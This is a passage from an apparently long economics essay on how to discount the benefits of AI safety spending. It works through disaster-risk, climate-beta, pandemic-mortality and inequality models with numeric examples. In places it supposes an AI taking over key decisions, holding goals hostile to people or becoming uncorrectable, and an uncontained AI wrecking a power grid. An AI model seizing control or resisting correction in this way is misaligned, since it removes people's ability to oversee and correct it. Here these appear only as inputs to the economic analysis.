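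This makes the case for AI safety stronger than premise 3 does, but a low discount rate is an awkward way to express it. The multiple of 1.9 is the same whether the catastrophe is ten or thirty years away, but the equivalent reduction in the yearly risk-free rate is 6.6 percentage points over ten years and only 2.2 over thirty. If the risk-free rate were 2%, the right rate for the cut in probability would be about −4.6% at ten years and −0.2% at thirty. It is simpler to multiply the expected benefit by 1.9 and then discount at the risk-free rate. Lowering the rate as well would count the same insurance value twice.

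### Recovery and everyday benefits

A yearly discount rate suits a danger that recurs. In the simplest disaster model of Giglio and colleagues, disasters can strike in any year and do permanent damage, so the value of insurance builds up over time and the discount rate is below the risk-free rate by the same amount at every horizon. Their main model lets the economy partly recover after a disaster. Protection is then most valuable immediately after the disaster, and the discount rate rises towards the risk-free rate for later benefits. For AI, much would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. They might replace a wrecked power grid within a decade, but not if the AI system that wrecked it were still uncontained.

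Safety research that makes a catastrophe less likely can also have benefits in ordinary times. It might prevent routine fraud or faulty software, and these savings would grow with the economy. Weitzman (2012), in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, examines investments that combine both kinds of benefit. Weitzman calls an investment tail-hedged if people can expect it to pay something even in the very worst states, and counts climate mitigation as one because a climate catastrophe would probably have caused those states.

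In Weitzman's model, part of the benefit rises and falls with aggregate consumption and the rest is independent of it. Weitzman discounts the first part at 7%, the average return on shares, and the second at 1%, the safe rate, then averages the two discount factors, not the two rates. If half the expected benefit is of each kind, the combined rate starts at 4% and falls to 3.6% at ten years, 2.8% at thirty and 1.7% at a hundred, because the half discounted at 7% makes up a shrinking share of the present value.

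This test is deliberately unfavourable because it assumes the project's benefits are positively correlated with consumption. Weitzman says that with a correlation of zero or less, the argument for a low rate is "almost too easy". But over the ten years or so that may matter most for AI, a safety programme with half its benefits ordinary would still face a rate close to the simple average. As Weitzman states, the model also covers only projects too small to change the economy's path, and serious efforts to prevent a catastrophe may well be larger.

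### When the project is large

A programme that removed the whole 1% chance of halved consumption would also lower the value of a safe future dollar from $1.03 to $1.00, changing the risk-free rate that analysts were using to value the programme. With a 1% risk, the change is small enough to ignore. With a 20% risk, the rule for small projects values complete prevention at 20% of a year's consumption, but people could give up at most 16.7% today without ending up worse off, because each dollar they sacrifice makes the next one harder to spare.

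Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study a society that faces several dangers of this size. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of present and future consumption that people would give up to avert it. Their simplest example has two dates, a γ of 2 and no time preference. Consumption today is 1, and a catastrophe will certainly halve it at the later date unless people pay to avert it. If this is the only danger, people would give up as much as 33% of consumption at both dates.

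Suppose a second catastrophe would also halve consumption, leaving a quarter if both strike. Willingness to pay to avert just one of them rises to 40%. If the other strikes, averting this one saves only a quarter of normal consumption (from 0.25 to 0.5) instead of a half, but people would be so poor that the smaller saving does twice as much for their wellbeing. The other catastrophe is a background risk that makes prevention more valuable whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 1, the smaller saving and the greater need cancel out.

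People would pay 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose each costs 35% of consumption to avert. Total welfare is −5 if people do nothing, −4.62 if they avert one and −4.73 if they avert both. The best policy is to avert only one, even though the two are identical and each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. After people pay to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

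The full model of Martin and Pindyck has any number of catastrophe types. Each type strikes at random with its own average frequency, and each strike permanently destroys a random fraction of consumption. The frequencies do not depend on the economy or on one another, so the causes are independent by assumption, and the benefits of prevention depend on one another all the same. Let w be the willingness to pay to eliminate one type, with all the others still in place, and let τ be the cost, as a permanent share of consumption. Define

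B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1,

which restate the benefit and the cost in terms of utility. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Eliminating one type of catastrophe removes one term from the total risk, so the benefits of several programmes add. Their costs multiply, because each programme takes its share from people whom the earlier ones have already made poorer. If society is already averting one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second is worth averting only if its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁, rather than 1 as under the ordinary rule.

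Tackling the worst danger first can therefore be a mistake. In one example, the first catastrophe costs a third of consumption to avert, and averting it is worth half of consumption. Two others each cost 20% to avert and are worth 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should pick the first. Averting all three would be better still, but averting just the two smaller ones is best. The same problem can arise with many small projects. Given a long list of dangers that each cost 1.5% of consumption to remove and are each worth 2%, a society with a γ of 2 should remove 17 of them, and one with a γ of 4 should remove only six.

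These results depend on how the model treats costs. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that if both catastrophes and prevention changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, each project could be evaluated separately and the ordinary rule would work. They reasonably consider this less realistic for costs, since a government that pays for safety research uses part of this year's output. The ordinary rule also works when γ is 1, but most of the finance literature puts it at 2 or more.

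The argument also covers programmes that only reduce a risk, which matters for AI because nobody is offering to eliminate the risk. In the model, a programme that halves a catastrophe's frequency has exactly half the B of one that eliminates it, but people would give up more than half as much consumption for it. If γ is 2 and they would give up 50% of consumption to eliminate the catastrophe, they would give up 33% to halve its frequency.

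### AI safety budgets as a share of GDP

The budgets economists discuss for AI are large compared with those of ordinary public projects. Jones, whose model concerns extinction, suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk occurs within two decades and the spending is effective enough. For comparison, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* puts spending to mitigate Covid-19 at 4% of GDP. With γ at 2, giving up 1% of consumption makes the next dollar about 2% more valuable, so the cost of a budget that size is still roughly marginal. Giving up 5% makes the next dollar 11% more valuable, or 23% with γ at 4.

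The larger complication is that efforts to reduce AI risk compete with efforts to reduce other dangers. Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven such dangers, using figures they describe as speculative. Several would kill people, and Martin and Pindyck convert those deaths into equivalent losses of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | Worth, γ = 2 | Avert it? | Worth, γ = 4 | Avert it? |
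|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes is worth more than it costs, yet the best policy averts only five of them when risk aversion, γ, is 2 and only four when γ is 4. A climate catastrophe ranks higher as γ rises because it is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses.

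AI is not among the seven, but the same formulas can take it in. Suppose it brings a 0.1% chance each year of permanently halving consumption. That number is purely illustrative. Keeping Martin and Pindyck's other assumptions, the share of consumption that people would give up to eliminate the AI risk is:

| Other dangers | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| All seven, with nobody averting any of them | 3.8% | 19% |
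| All seven, after society has paid to avert those marked "yes" | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The case for spending on AI safety is strongest when society neglects other catastrophes. If society already pays to avert them, reducing the AI risk is worth little more than it would be if AI were the only catastrophic risk. With γ = 2, a safety programme that permanently costs 1% of consumption must remove about 26% of the AI risk to break even in the first case, and about 38% in the second.

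The 19% figure is suspect because, with γ at 4, the worst viruses and climate outcomes already account for most of the expected loss of wellbeing, and adding a little more risk makes the result enormous. Slightly fatter tails would make expected utility in the model infinite. A budget request based on this figure would therefore depend on the assumed shape of the climate risk.

Background risk can also reduce the amount worth spending on prevention. In *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, Barro (2013) treats prevention as insurance that lowers the yearly probability of an environmental disaster, and finds that a higher risk of wars and depressions slightly reduces the best budget, from 4.2% of GDP to 3.9% in one case. Martin and Pindyck use a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time. Barro separates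 the two and assumes that people dislike risk strongly but shift consumption between years quite readily. Extra risk then makes investing in the future less attractive, and this outweighs the greater need for protection.

Barro's model gives the best yearly budget directly. Its disasters follow the sizes of 185 historical collapses in GDP, which average 21%, and γ is 3.3. An environmental disaster starts with a probability of 1% a year, and the budget depends on how well the spending works:

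| Share of the disaster risk that the first 1% of GDP removes | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Less than about 8% | nothing |
| 10% | 1.4% of GDP |
| 14% | 3.6% |
| 18% | 4.2% |
| 39% | 3.5% |
| 63% | 2.5% |

The budget eventually falls as effectiveness rises, because highly effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove. When effectiveness is low, a small difference in it determines whether a programme is worth more than 1% of GDP or nothing.

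A lower discount rate does not always mean a bigger budget in this model. Reducing pure time preference from 4.4% to 3% raises the best budget from 4.2% to 6.3% of GDP. But if people mind risk less or disasters are smaller, the required return falls and the best budget shrinks, because there is less to insure against. Raising γ to 5 increases both the required return and the best budget, which rises to 7.2% of GDP.

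The probability of disaster matters at least as much. If it starts at 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the 4.2% budget drops to 0.7%. Barro could not estimate that probability from historical collapses because he found no environmental disasters among them. He also could not judge whether an effect of 10% for the first 1% of GDP spent was "roughly correct or way too big or way too small".

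## Catastrophes that strike a world made rich by AI

The AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may first make people much richer. If faster AI progress brings both more growth and more danger, the benefits of safety work come mostly in worlds where people are already rich and an extra dollar adds little to their wellbeing. Those benefits then have a positive beta, so the right discount rate is above the risk-free rate.

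This effect works against the insurance value of prevention. Climate economists have tried to measure both, but they disagree about which is stronger. Their estimates are the best available guide to which might be stronger for AI.

### The climate beta

The climate beta is the consumption beta of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) begins with a simple model of one future date, in which emissions are proportional to output, warming is proportional to total emissions, and damage is proportional to warming raised to the power k. If k is 2, doubling the warming quadruples the damage. The benefit of cutting a ton of emissions is the damage that ton would have done.

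Suppose first that only economic growth is uncertain. If productivity rises faster than expected, people consume more and emit more, and each further ton does more harm when k is above 1. In most climate models, a given amount of warming also destroys a fixed share of output, so the same warming destroys more in a richer world. Together, these effects give a beta of about k as long as total damage is small. If warming instead destroys a fixed amount of goods, however rich the world is, beta is about k − 1.

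If growth is known and only the climate's response to emissions is uncertain, beta is negative, because a more sensitive climate lowers consumption and raises the benefit of cutting emissions. Beta is roughly −(1 − D)/D, where D is the share of output lost to warming. With a loss of 5%, it is about −19, because a small fall in consumption accompanies a large proportional rise in the benefit.

When both are uncertain, the overall beta is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the variance in log consumption each one causes. With k at 2 and damage at 5% of output, the climate would have to cause about a tenth of that variance to bring beta down to zero.

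To estimate the real proportions, Dietz and colleagues used a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They ran it 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs, and measured the benefit of removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015. Their productivity shocks came from American and British data for 1820 to 2010. These are the betas they found when emissions follow a business-as-usual path:

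| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Growth dominates for about a century, even though the model allows for extreme warming and steeply rising damage. The climate matters more later, but beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout if governments cut emissions with the aim of limiting warming to 2°C. The weakest input is the assumption about how damage changes with income, because Dietz and colleagues had only one study to base it on and call the evidence very thin.

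### Why a high beta can make a project more valuable

As in the French flood guidance, a benefit with a beta of one grows with the economy. Suppose two projects, one with a beta of zero and the other with a beta of one, would yield the same benefit if consumption stayed at today's level, and growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4%. In thirty years, the expected benefit of the second project is 87% larger. With γ at 2, its discount rate is also 0.32 percentage points higher, but this reduces the present value of each expected dollar by only 9%. The second project is therefore worth 70% more.

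Dietz and colleagues show that a project's value rises with its beta whenever beta is above γ − μ/σ², which is −10.5 in this example. They conclude that a high climate beta strengthens the case for cutting emissions, even though it raises the discount rate.

That conclusion holds only if the risk premium is small. Dietz and colleagues lean towards the premium observed in financial markets when they discuss the discount rate itself, and they put it at about 5 percentage points per unit of beta. At that premium, the project with a beta of one would be worth 58% less than the other, rather than 70% more. At the 2.2 points Gollier uses, the two projects are worth almost the same.

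Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, points out that analysts who raise the discount rate because climate damage grows with the economy must also include that growth in the damage they are discounting. This holds whichever premium is right. Many analysts raise the rate without including the growth, and so undervalue emissions cuts. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to estimate the damage a catastrophe would do to today's economy, then discount it at a rate suited to a much richer one.

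Prest also assumes that uncertainty about growth is more persistent than in the standard formula. In that formula, good and bad years cancel out, so average growth over a century is almost certain. Prest follows long-run forecasts in which fast growth may last for generations, so the risk premium rises with the horizon. Uncertainty about AI is mostly persistent, since the main question is which path the economy will take.

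### Disagreement about the sign

Prest puts the climate beta at about 0.9 in GIVE, a newer model of climate damage, and reports that the 2023 version of DICE assumes 0.6. Other economists argue that the beta is much lower or even negative.

A link between growth and danger is not enough to make beta positive. The main model of Giglio and colleagues has such a link, but its discount rate stays below the risk-free rate because a disaster can leave people poorer than they were before the extra growth. Giglio and colleagues support their approach with house prices in four coastal US states. When the share of property listings that mention climate risk doubles, homes in flood zones lose 2% to 3% of their value relative to similar homes nearby, while rents do not change. This is good evidence that buyers care about future climate damage, but it gives little indication of whether that damage will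 come when people are rich or poor.

Lemoine (2015) points out in *The Climate Risk Premium* that cutting a ton of carbon dioxide prevents less warming in a rich world with high emissions, because each additional ton traps less heat than the one before. In a 2016 draft, uncertainty about growth, weather, warming and damage raises the value of cutting a ton from $222 to $300. In the published version (Lemoine 2021), the increase is more than 20%.

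The draft's calculations do not support Prest's listing of Lemoine among the economists who argue for a negative beta. With all four kinds of uncertainty included, the adjustment for risk raises the discount rate. Emissions cuts still become more valuable, because precaution lowers the risk-free rate by more.

Beta may also change over time. Zhou and van der Ploeg (2024) model an economy that moves from carbon-intensive to green production. They find that the climate beta can turn negative for part of the transition if the two kinds of production are close substitutes and the shocks to them are only weakly correlated.

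### A slow world and a fast world

Suppose people consume $50,000 a year today and AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. In both cases a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of consumption. Suppose also that γ is 2 and the rate of pure time preference is zero.

| | Slow AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption without a catastrophe | $75,000 | $250,000 |
| Value today of an extra dollar | 44 cents | 4 cents |
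| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 10% |
| Loss if it happens | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss | $75 | $2,500 |

A programme that prevented the catastrophe in both worlds would save each person $1,288 on average. Those savings are worth only about $67 today, because 97% of them come in the fast world, where a dollar is worth 4 cents. Discounting at the risk-free rate gives $312, 4.7 times the true value, because it values every dollar saved like a safe dollar, at 24 cents, which is the average of 4 cents in the fast world and 44 cents in the other.

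The benefit has a beta of about 2.9. If these worlds are thirty years away, the risk-free rate is 4.7% and the right discount rate for the programme is 9.9%. If they are ten years away, the rates are 14.2% and 29.6%.

In the example, the gap arises because a catastrophe is more likely in the fast world and would destroy more consumption there. If a catastrophe cost the same number of dollars in both worlds, the overstatement would be a factor of 3.2. If the chance of catastrophe were the same in both but the loss were still a tenth of consumption, it would be a factor of 1.8. Premise 3 can therefore fail even if AI growth doesn't affect the probability of catastrophe, because richer people have more to lose.

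A programme's benefit depends on how much risk it removes, which may differ from how much risk exists. Safety researchers might have less time in the fast world, or face systems they understand less well. If their work lowered the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point in each world, the overstatement would again be 1.8 times, however dangerous the fast world was. This resembles Lemoine's point that cutting one more ton of carbon dioxide does not necessarily help most in the worlds that warm most.

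In these figures, every dollar is worth what it would be if the catastrophe had not made people poorer. Counting the full fall in wellbeing reduces the overstatement from a factor of 4.7 to 4.2, a small change because the loss is only a tenth of consumption. The insurance effect becomes important for larger losses. The next table shows the risk-free valuation divided by the true value, for prevention and for a relief programme that replaces a small fraction of whatever people lose. A number below 1 means using the risk-free rate undervalues the programme.

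| Loss of consumption | Prevention | Small relief payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The answer reverses for relief at a loss of about 55%. It never reverses for prevention in this example, though the overstatement falls as low as about 1.2 times. After a 70% loss, people in the fast world still consume $75,000, as much as people in the slow world without a catastrophe. Prevention would keep their consumption at $250,000, and most of the dollars it saves would go to people who are already well off.

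The result depends on both γ and the size of the loss. With γ at 4, discounting at the risk-free rate overstates the value of preventing a 10% loss by a factor of about 11. These calculations all concern lost goods, and deaths need separate treatment because people pay more to avoid a risk of dying as they grow richer.

Extra danger in the fast world still makes safety work more valuable. If the chance of catastrophe there were 1% instead of 10%, preventing it in both worlds would be worth about $22 per person instead of $67. But people who debate AI risk often start from an overall probability. The average in the example is 5.5%, and if each world had that risk, prevention would be worth $119. Shifting the danger towards the fast world while keeping the same average raises the expected loss by 44% but lowers the value of preventing it by 44%. The favourable result for climate policy does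 not carry over because it holds fixed the benefit at today's level of consumption, whereas this comparison holds fixed the average probability.

### Evidence on AI growth and AI risk

Everything then turns on how closely AI growth and AI risk are connected. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out scenarios that make the connection as tight as possible. They use four probabilities:

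- p₁, that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives
- p₂, that this AI then takes over the most important decisions
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong

The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

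Both terms contain p₂, so doom requires a takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires one too, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They set growth at 1.75% a year without a takeover and consider rates of 5% to 40% with one. AI therefore poses no existential risk in their slow-growing worlds. Their theory of why growth and danger might go together is coherent, but they assume the correlation rather than derive it from evidence.

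We can also infer little about the correlation from an overall probability of doom. If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of a takeover is 25%, three in four takeovers end badly, and the chance of doom is 19%. In another of their illustrations, p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0.8, and p₃ and p₄ are each 0.1. The chance of doom is then 15%, but a takeover is 80% likely and fewer than one in five takeovers end badly.

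Suppose a takeover leads to the fast world of the earlier example, anything else leads to the slow one, and the catastrophe, instead of doom, reduces survivors' consumption by a tenth. Before accounting for the fall in consumption itself, discounting at the risk-free rate overstates the value of prevention by a factor of 8.6 with the first set of probabilities and 3.0 with the second. Forecasters who roughly agree about the chance of doom could still disagree greatly about the discount rate.

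The timing of the catastrophe matters too. In these scenarios, rapid growth begins only with the takeover. An AI hostile to human interests from the start would strike before growth had made people any richer. If its goals went wrong after ten years of growth at 30%, its victims would be about twenty times richer. Preventing the early catastrophe would save some consumption while people still valued it highly, as well as the later riches.

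Growiec and Prettner also consider danger that builds up as the economy grows. They start from a formula that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell proposed for economies still under human control. In slightly different notation, the yearly probability of extinction is

h = h₀ · C^ε · S^(−φ),

where C is consumption, S is spending on safety, and ε and φ measure how strongly each affects the danger. If nobody spends more on safety, growth makes the world more dangerous. If safety spending rises in proportion to consumption, the danger still grows when ε exceeds φ but shrinks when φ exceeds ε. Aschenbrenner and Trammell expect people to devote more effort to safety as they notice the danger, so that risk first rises with income and then falls. A single beta could not describe both phases.

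Growiec and Prettner use their scenarios mainly to ask how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. If growth after a takeover is 30%, pure time preference is 3% and γ is 1.5, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If γ is 1, the limit rises to 45%, but the planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk. These results support large safety budgets, but they come from the value of survival and are not evidence about the beta of AI safety.

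Dietz and colleagues could estimate the climate beta because they had two centuries of productivity data and a physical account of how output leads to warming. For AI, Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of their four probabilities, and they describe their own numbers as rough guesses. Asking forecasters for those four probabilities would help, but it would help more to ask them how likely a catastrophe is if growth exceeds 10% a year and if it stays below 3%. They would also need to estimate how much consumption survivors would lose in each case, and by how many percentage points a given programme would lower the risk.

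Those questions should cover accidents and deliberate misuse, which Growiec and Prettner leave out of their scenarios. Someone could use AI to make a weapon without any takeover or surge in growth, so this danger might be similar in slow and fast worlds. Adding a 5% chance of such a catastrophe to both worlds in the original example lowers the overstatement from a factor of 4.7 to 2.9.

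## Catastrophes that leave average consumption unchanged

Premise 3 is closest to true when a catastrophe hardly changes average consumption. An engineered disease could kill millions while the survivors consume as much as before. Most people could also lose work and power to AI while total output holds steady or grows. The benefits of preventing such events may be uncorrelated with average consumption, but the losses could still be enormous.

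### Deaths that leave survivors as rich as before

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend their earlier work on lost consumption to events that kill people. They use the influenza of 1918–19 as their example because it killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP or on what survivors consumed. An equally deadly outbreak today could kill more than ten million Americans.

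To compare deaths with lost consumption, they need a figure for the utility of someone who has died, and they reject three candidates. Setting the dead person's consumption to zero makes the loss infinite whenever γ is above 1. Measuring utility from the lowest consumption that makes life tolerable avoids the infinite loss, but they see no obvious way to estimate that level, and consumption in their model could fall below it. The usual method sets utility itself to zero at death. With γ at 2 and no constant added to the utility formula, a person who consumes one unit has a utility of −1, so death would change it by only 1. A 75% cut in consumption would change it by 3, yet most people would much rather live on a quarter of their income than die.

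Martin and Pindyck instead work backwards from the VSL. Studies of how people trade money against risk, for example by taking dangerous jobs, put it at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. If the multiple is s, the utility lost in a death must be

u(c) − v(c) = s·c·u′(c),

where v(c) is the utility assigned to the dead, including whatever other people gain from their bequests. With constant relative risk aversion, a living person would suffer the same loss if consumption fell to a fraction

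[1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1−γ))

of its earlier level. With s at 7 and γ at 2, the fraction is one-eighth. Each death therefore counts like an 87.5% cut in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people counts like a 26% cut in everyone's. Losing 5% of everyone's consumption would do less than a sixth as much harm.

The 26% measures how bad the pandemic is, not a drop in consumption. Survivors consume as much as before, so an extra dollar is worth no more to them, and a food reserve for such a pandemic has no insurance value. Putting the 26% into the stochastic discount factor would therefore be a mistake. Preventing the pandemic is valuable because it keeps people alive, and the value of that depends on the level of utility.

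In the lower-risk version of the full model, pandemics strike every 50 years and kill 4% of the population, on average. Economic disasters strike independently. With γ at 3 and pure time preference at 5%, people would permanently give up about 10% of their consumption to eliminate pandemics. Roughly a third of that comes from the background risk of economic disasters, without which the figure would be about 6%. In a higher-risk version, where pandemics are twice as frequent and economic disasters do more cumulative damage, people would give up 18%.

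Premise 3 is true of these pandemics by construction, because the number of deaths is statistically independent of consumption per person. Even so, Martin and Pindyck estimate the benefit of preventing them at around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

The weakest part of the calculation is applying the VSL to so many deaths at once. Applying it to every American gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of forty years of US GDP. Martin and Pindyck also cite an estimate that people with a VSL of $8.4 million would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. They defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They also find that reducing s to 2 or 3 still leaves a willingness to pay of 4% to 9%.

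That defence weakens as the death toll rises. Under their formula with γ at 4, the death of 80% of the population is as bad as a 62% cut in everyone's consumption. This implies that those deaths would be less bad than an 80% cut in everyone's consumption, which is hard to believe.

### The discount rate for lives saved

Even if deaths are independent of consumption, the money value of preventing them rises with consumption, because people pay more to avoid a risk of dying as they get richer. Saving a life is therefore worth more dollars in richer futures, where an extra dollar adds less to welfare.

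In the earlier example with γ at 2, consumption in ten years was equally likely to be the same as today or 50% higher. Suppose the VSL is $10 million today and rises in proportion to consumption. Preventing a death in the stagnant future is worth $10 million today. In the richer future, the VSL is $15 million, but each dollar is worth only 44 cents today, so preventing a death is worth $6.7 million. The correct present value is the average of the two, $8.3 million. Discounting the expected VSL of $12.5 million at the risk-free rate gives $9.0 million, which is 8% too high. Discounting today's VSL of $10 million at the same rate ignores the growth in the VSL and gives $7.2 million, which is 13% too low.

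The consumption beta of saving lives is therefore the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when consumption rises by 1%. Martin and Pindyck assume an elasticity of 1. They cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.6, but also an argument that such low figures are inconsistent with a γ above 1. In Jones's formula, where death brings a utility of zero, the elasticity is higher than γ. With γ at 2 and Gollier's premium of 2.2 percentage points per unit of beta, the discount rate for saving lives could be from 1.1 to more than 4.4 points above the risk-free rate. As with climate damage, a higher elasticity also makes the expected benefit grow faster, which works against the higher discount rate.

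AI-assisted pandemics would fit the model if AI mainly made deadly outbreaks more frequent. The next table applies Martin and Pindyck's formulas and lower-risk assumptions to outbreaks that kill 4% of people on average. The frequencies are illustrative. Each entry is the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to prevent the extra outbreaks, while the ordinary risk of pandemics remains.

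| Extra pandemics due to AI | VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption | VSL of 3 times lifetime consumption |
|---|---|---|
| One every 1,000 years | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| One every 200 years | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| One every 50 years | 7.8% | 3.9% |

A programme that removed a tenth of the extra risk would be worth about a tenth of these amounts. The frequency matters far more here than the discount rate and is much more uncertain.

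Another pandemic might reduce survivors' consumption more than the 1918 one did. Martin and Pindyck acknowledged in July 2020 that a serious pandemic can reduce survivors' consumption, as Covid-19 was then doing. If a catastrophe has this effect, preventing it also has insurance value. But a catastrophe could instead raise survivors' consumption, since they inherit the property of the dead, and some models of the value of life assume that this makes them richer.

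### Winners and losers with the same average

Suppose everyone consumes $50,000 today, and 80% of people live off their work while the other 20% own the AI systems that could replace it. The table shows two ways AI could halve the workers' consumption. In one, the owners gain exactly what the workers lose. In the other, output also rises by half, and the owners receive all of the increase. In both cases, γ is 2 and there is no pure time preference.

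| | Today | Displacement, same average | Displacement, average up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker consumes | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each owner consumes | $50,000 | $150,000 | $275,000 |
| Average | $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Equal consumption that would give the same total wellbeing | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,600 |

In a representative-agent model, the agent consumes the average, so the model shows no loss in the first case and a large gain in the second. But total wellbeing falls in both cases, by as much as if everyone had lost about 40% of their consumption. The owners' gains add little to the total because extra dollars do little for the wellbeing of people who are already rich. The last row could not exceed $31,250 however much the owners consumed. With γ = 1, the losses are smaller, and the last row would be $35,800 and $40,400.

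Now suppose the first kind of displacement has a 10% chance of happening. Average consumption will be $50,000 whether or not it does, so every possible benefit is uncorrelated with average consumption and premise 3 holds exactly. The representative agent's risk-free rate is zero, so a fund that pays each displaced worker $100 appears to be worth $10 per worker. It is worth $40 to the worker, because the money arrives when a dollar is worth $4 to them. Discounting the expected payment at the worker's own risk-free rate, which reflects the chance of displacement, gives only $13. The remaining $27 comes from the covariance between the payment and the worker's marginal utility, which disappears when consumption is averaged across people.

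If output also rises by half, the representative-agent model gets the sign of the risk adjustment wrong too. It values a dollar after displacement at 44 cents, because the average person is richer, while the workers who need the money value it at $4. The model would therefore treat a programme to protect these workers as one that pays off in good times, and discount its benefits at more than the risk-free rate.

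### When people cannot buy insurance

Average consumption would be a better guide if workers and owners had insured one another in advance. The owners would then have paid the workers after displacement, and everyone's consumption would have moved together. But nobody sells insurance against a collapse in the value of a whole profession, so markets are what economists call incomplete.

Constantinides and Duffie (1996), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, worked out what happens to the Euler equation when people face lasting shocks to their income that they cannot insure. Suppose each person's consumption growth equals the average growth multiplied by a random factor, lognormally distributed with a mean of one. Let y be the standard deviation, across people, of the logarithm of that factor. Averaging marginal utility over everyone, with the same property of the normal distribution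 as before, gives

M = e^(−δ) (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) · e^(½γ(γ+1)y²),

where C is average consumption. The first two factors are the representative agent's stochastic discount factor. The last one depends on how far people's fortunes diverge. With γ at 2, a y of 10% makes an extra dollar worth 3% more, and a y of 50% makes it worth more than twice as much, with no change in the average. A benefit can therefore be uncorrelated with average consumption and still be correlated with marginal utility, if it comes when people's fortunes diverge most.

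Krueger and Lustig (2006) show in *When is Market Incompleteness Irrelevant for the Price of Aggregate Risk* that uninsured risk leaves the premium for aggregate risk unchanged if the spread of individual fortunes is independent of shocks to the whole economy and average growth in one period is independent of average growth in other periods. An AI takeoff that raised output and displaced workers at the same time would violate the first condition.

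Evidence from financial markets gives some support to counting changes in individual households' consumption, not just in the average. Brav, Constantinides and Geczy (2002), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and Limited Participation*, averaged individual American households' marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which each would trade consumption now for consumption later. For 1982 to 1996, this average explained the equity premium with low and plausible values of γ, while the average household's consumption cannot. *Asset Pricing with Countercyclical Household Consumption Risk* finds that shocks to household consumption are persistent, skewed towards large losses and worse in recessions. However, *The Implications of Heterogeneity and Inequality for Asset Pricing*, a survey of the field, starts from a case in which differences between investors have no effect on risk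 premiums.

This history also differs from the AI case in timing. In a recession, individual losses are worst when average consumption is falling, so a representative-agent model understates the need for money but correctly shows it rising. If AI displaced people during a boom, average consumption would be rising when their need was greatest. We cannot estimate the size of that effect from data on past recessions.

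### Hedging against AI with AI shares

*Hedging the Singularity* applies this reasoning to an AI takeoff. AI agents generated its model and almost all of its text from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, who wrote the preface and most of an appendix. In the model, a household owns ordinary shares but cannot buy the private stakes of AI founders and early investors, some of whose companies do not exist yet. The household therefore values assets according to its own consumption, which falls by 25% in a takeoff even though total consumption rises by 50%.

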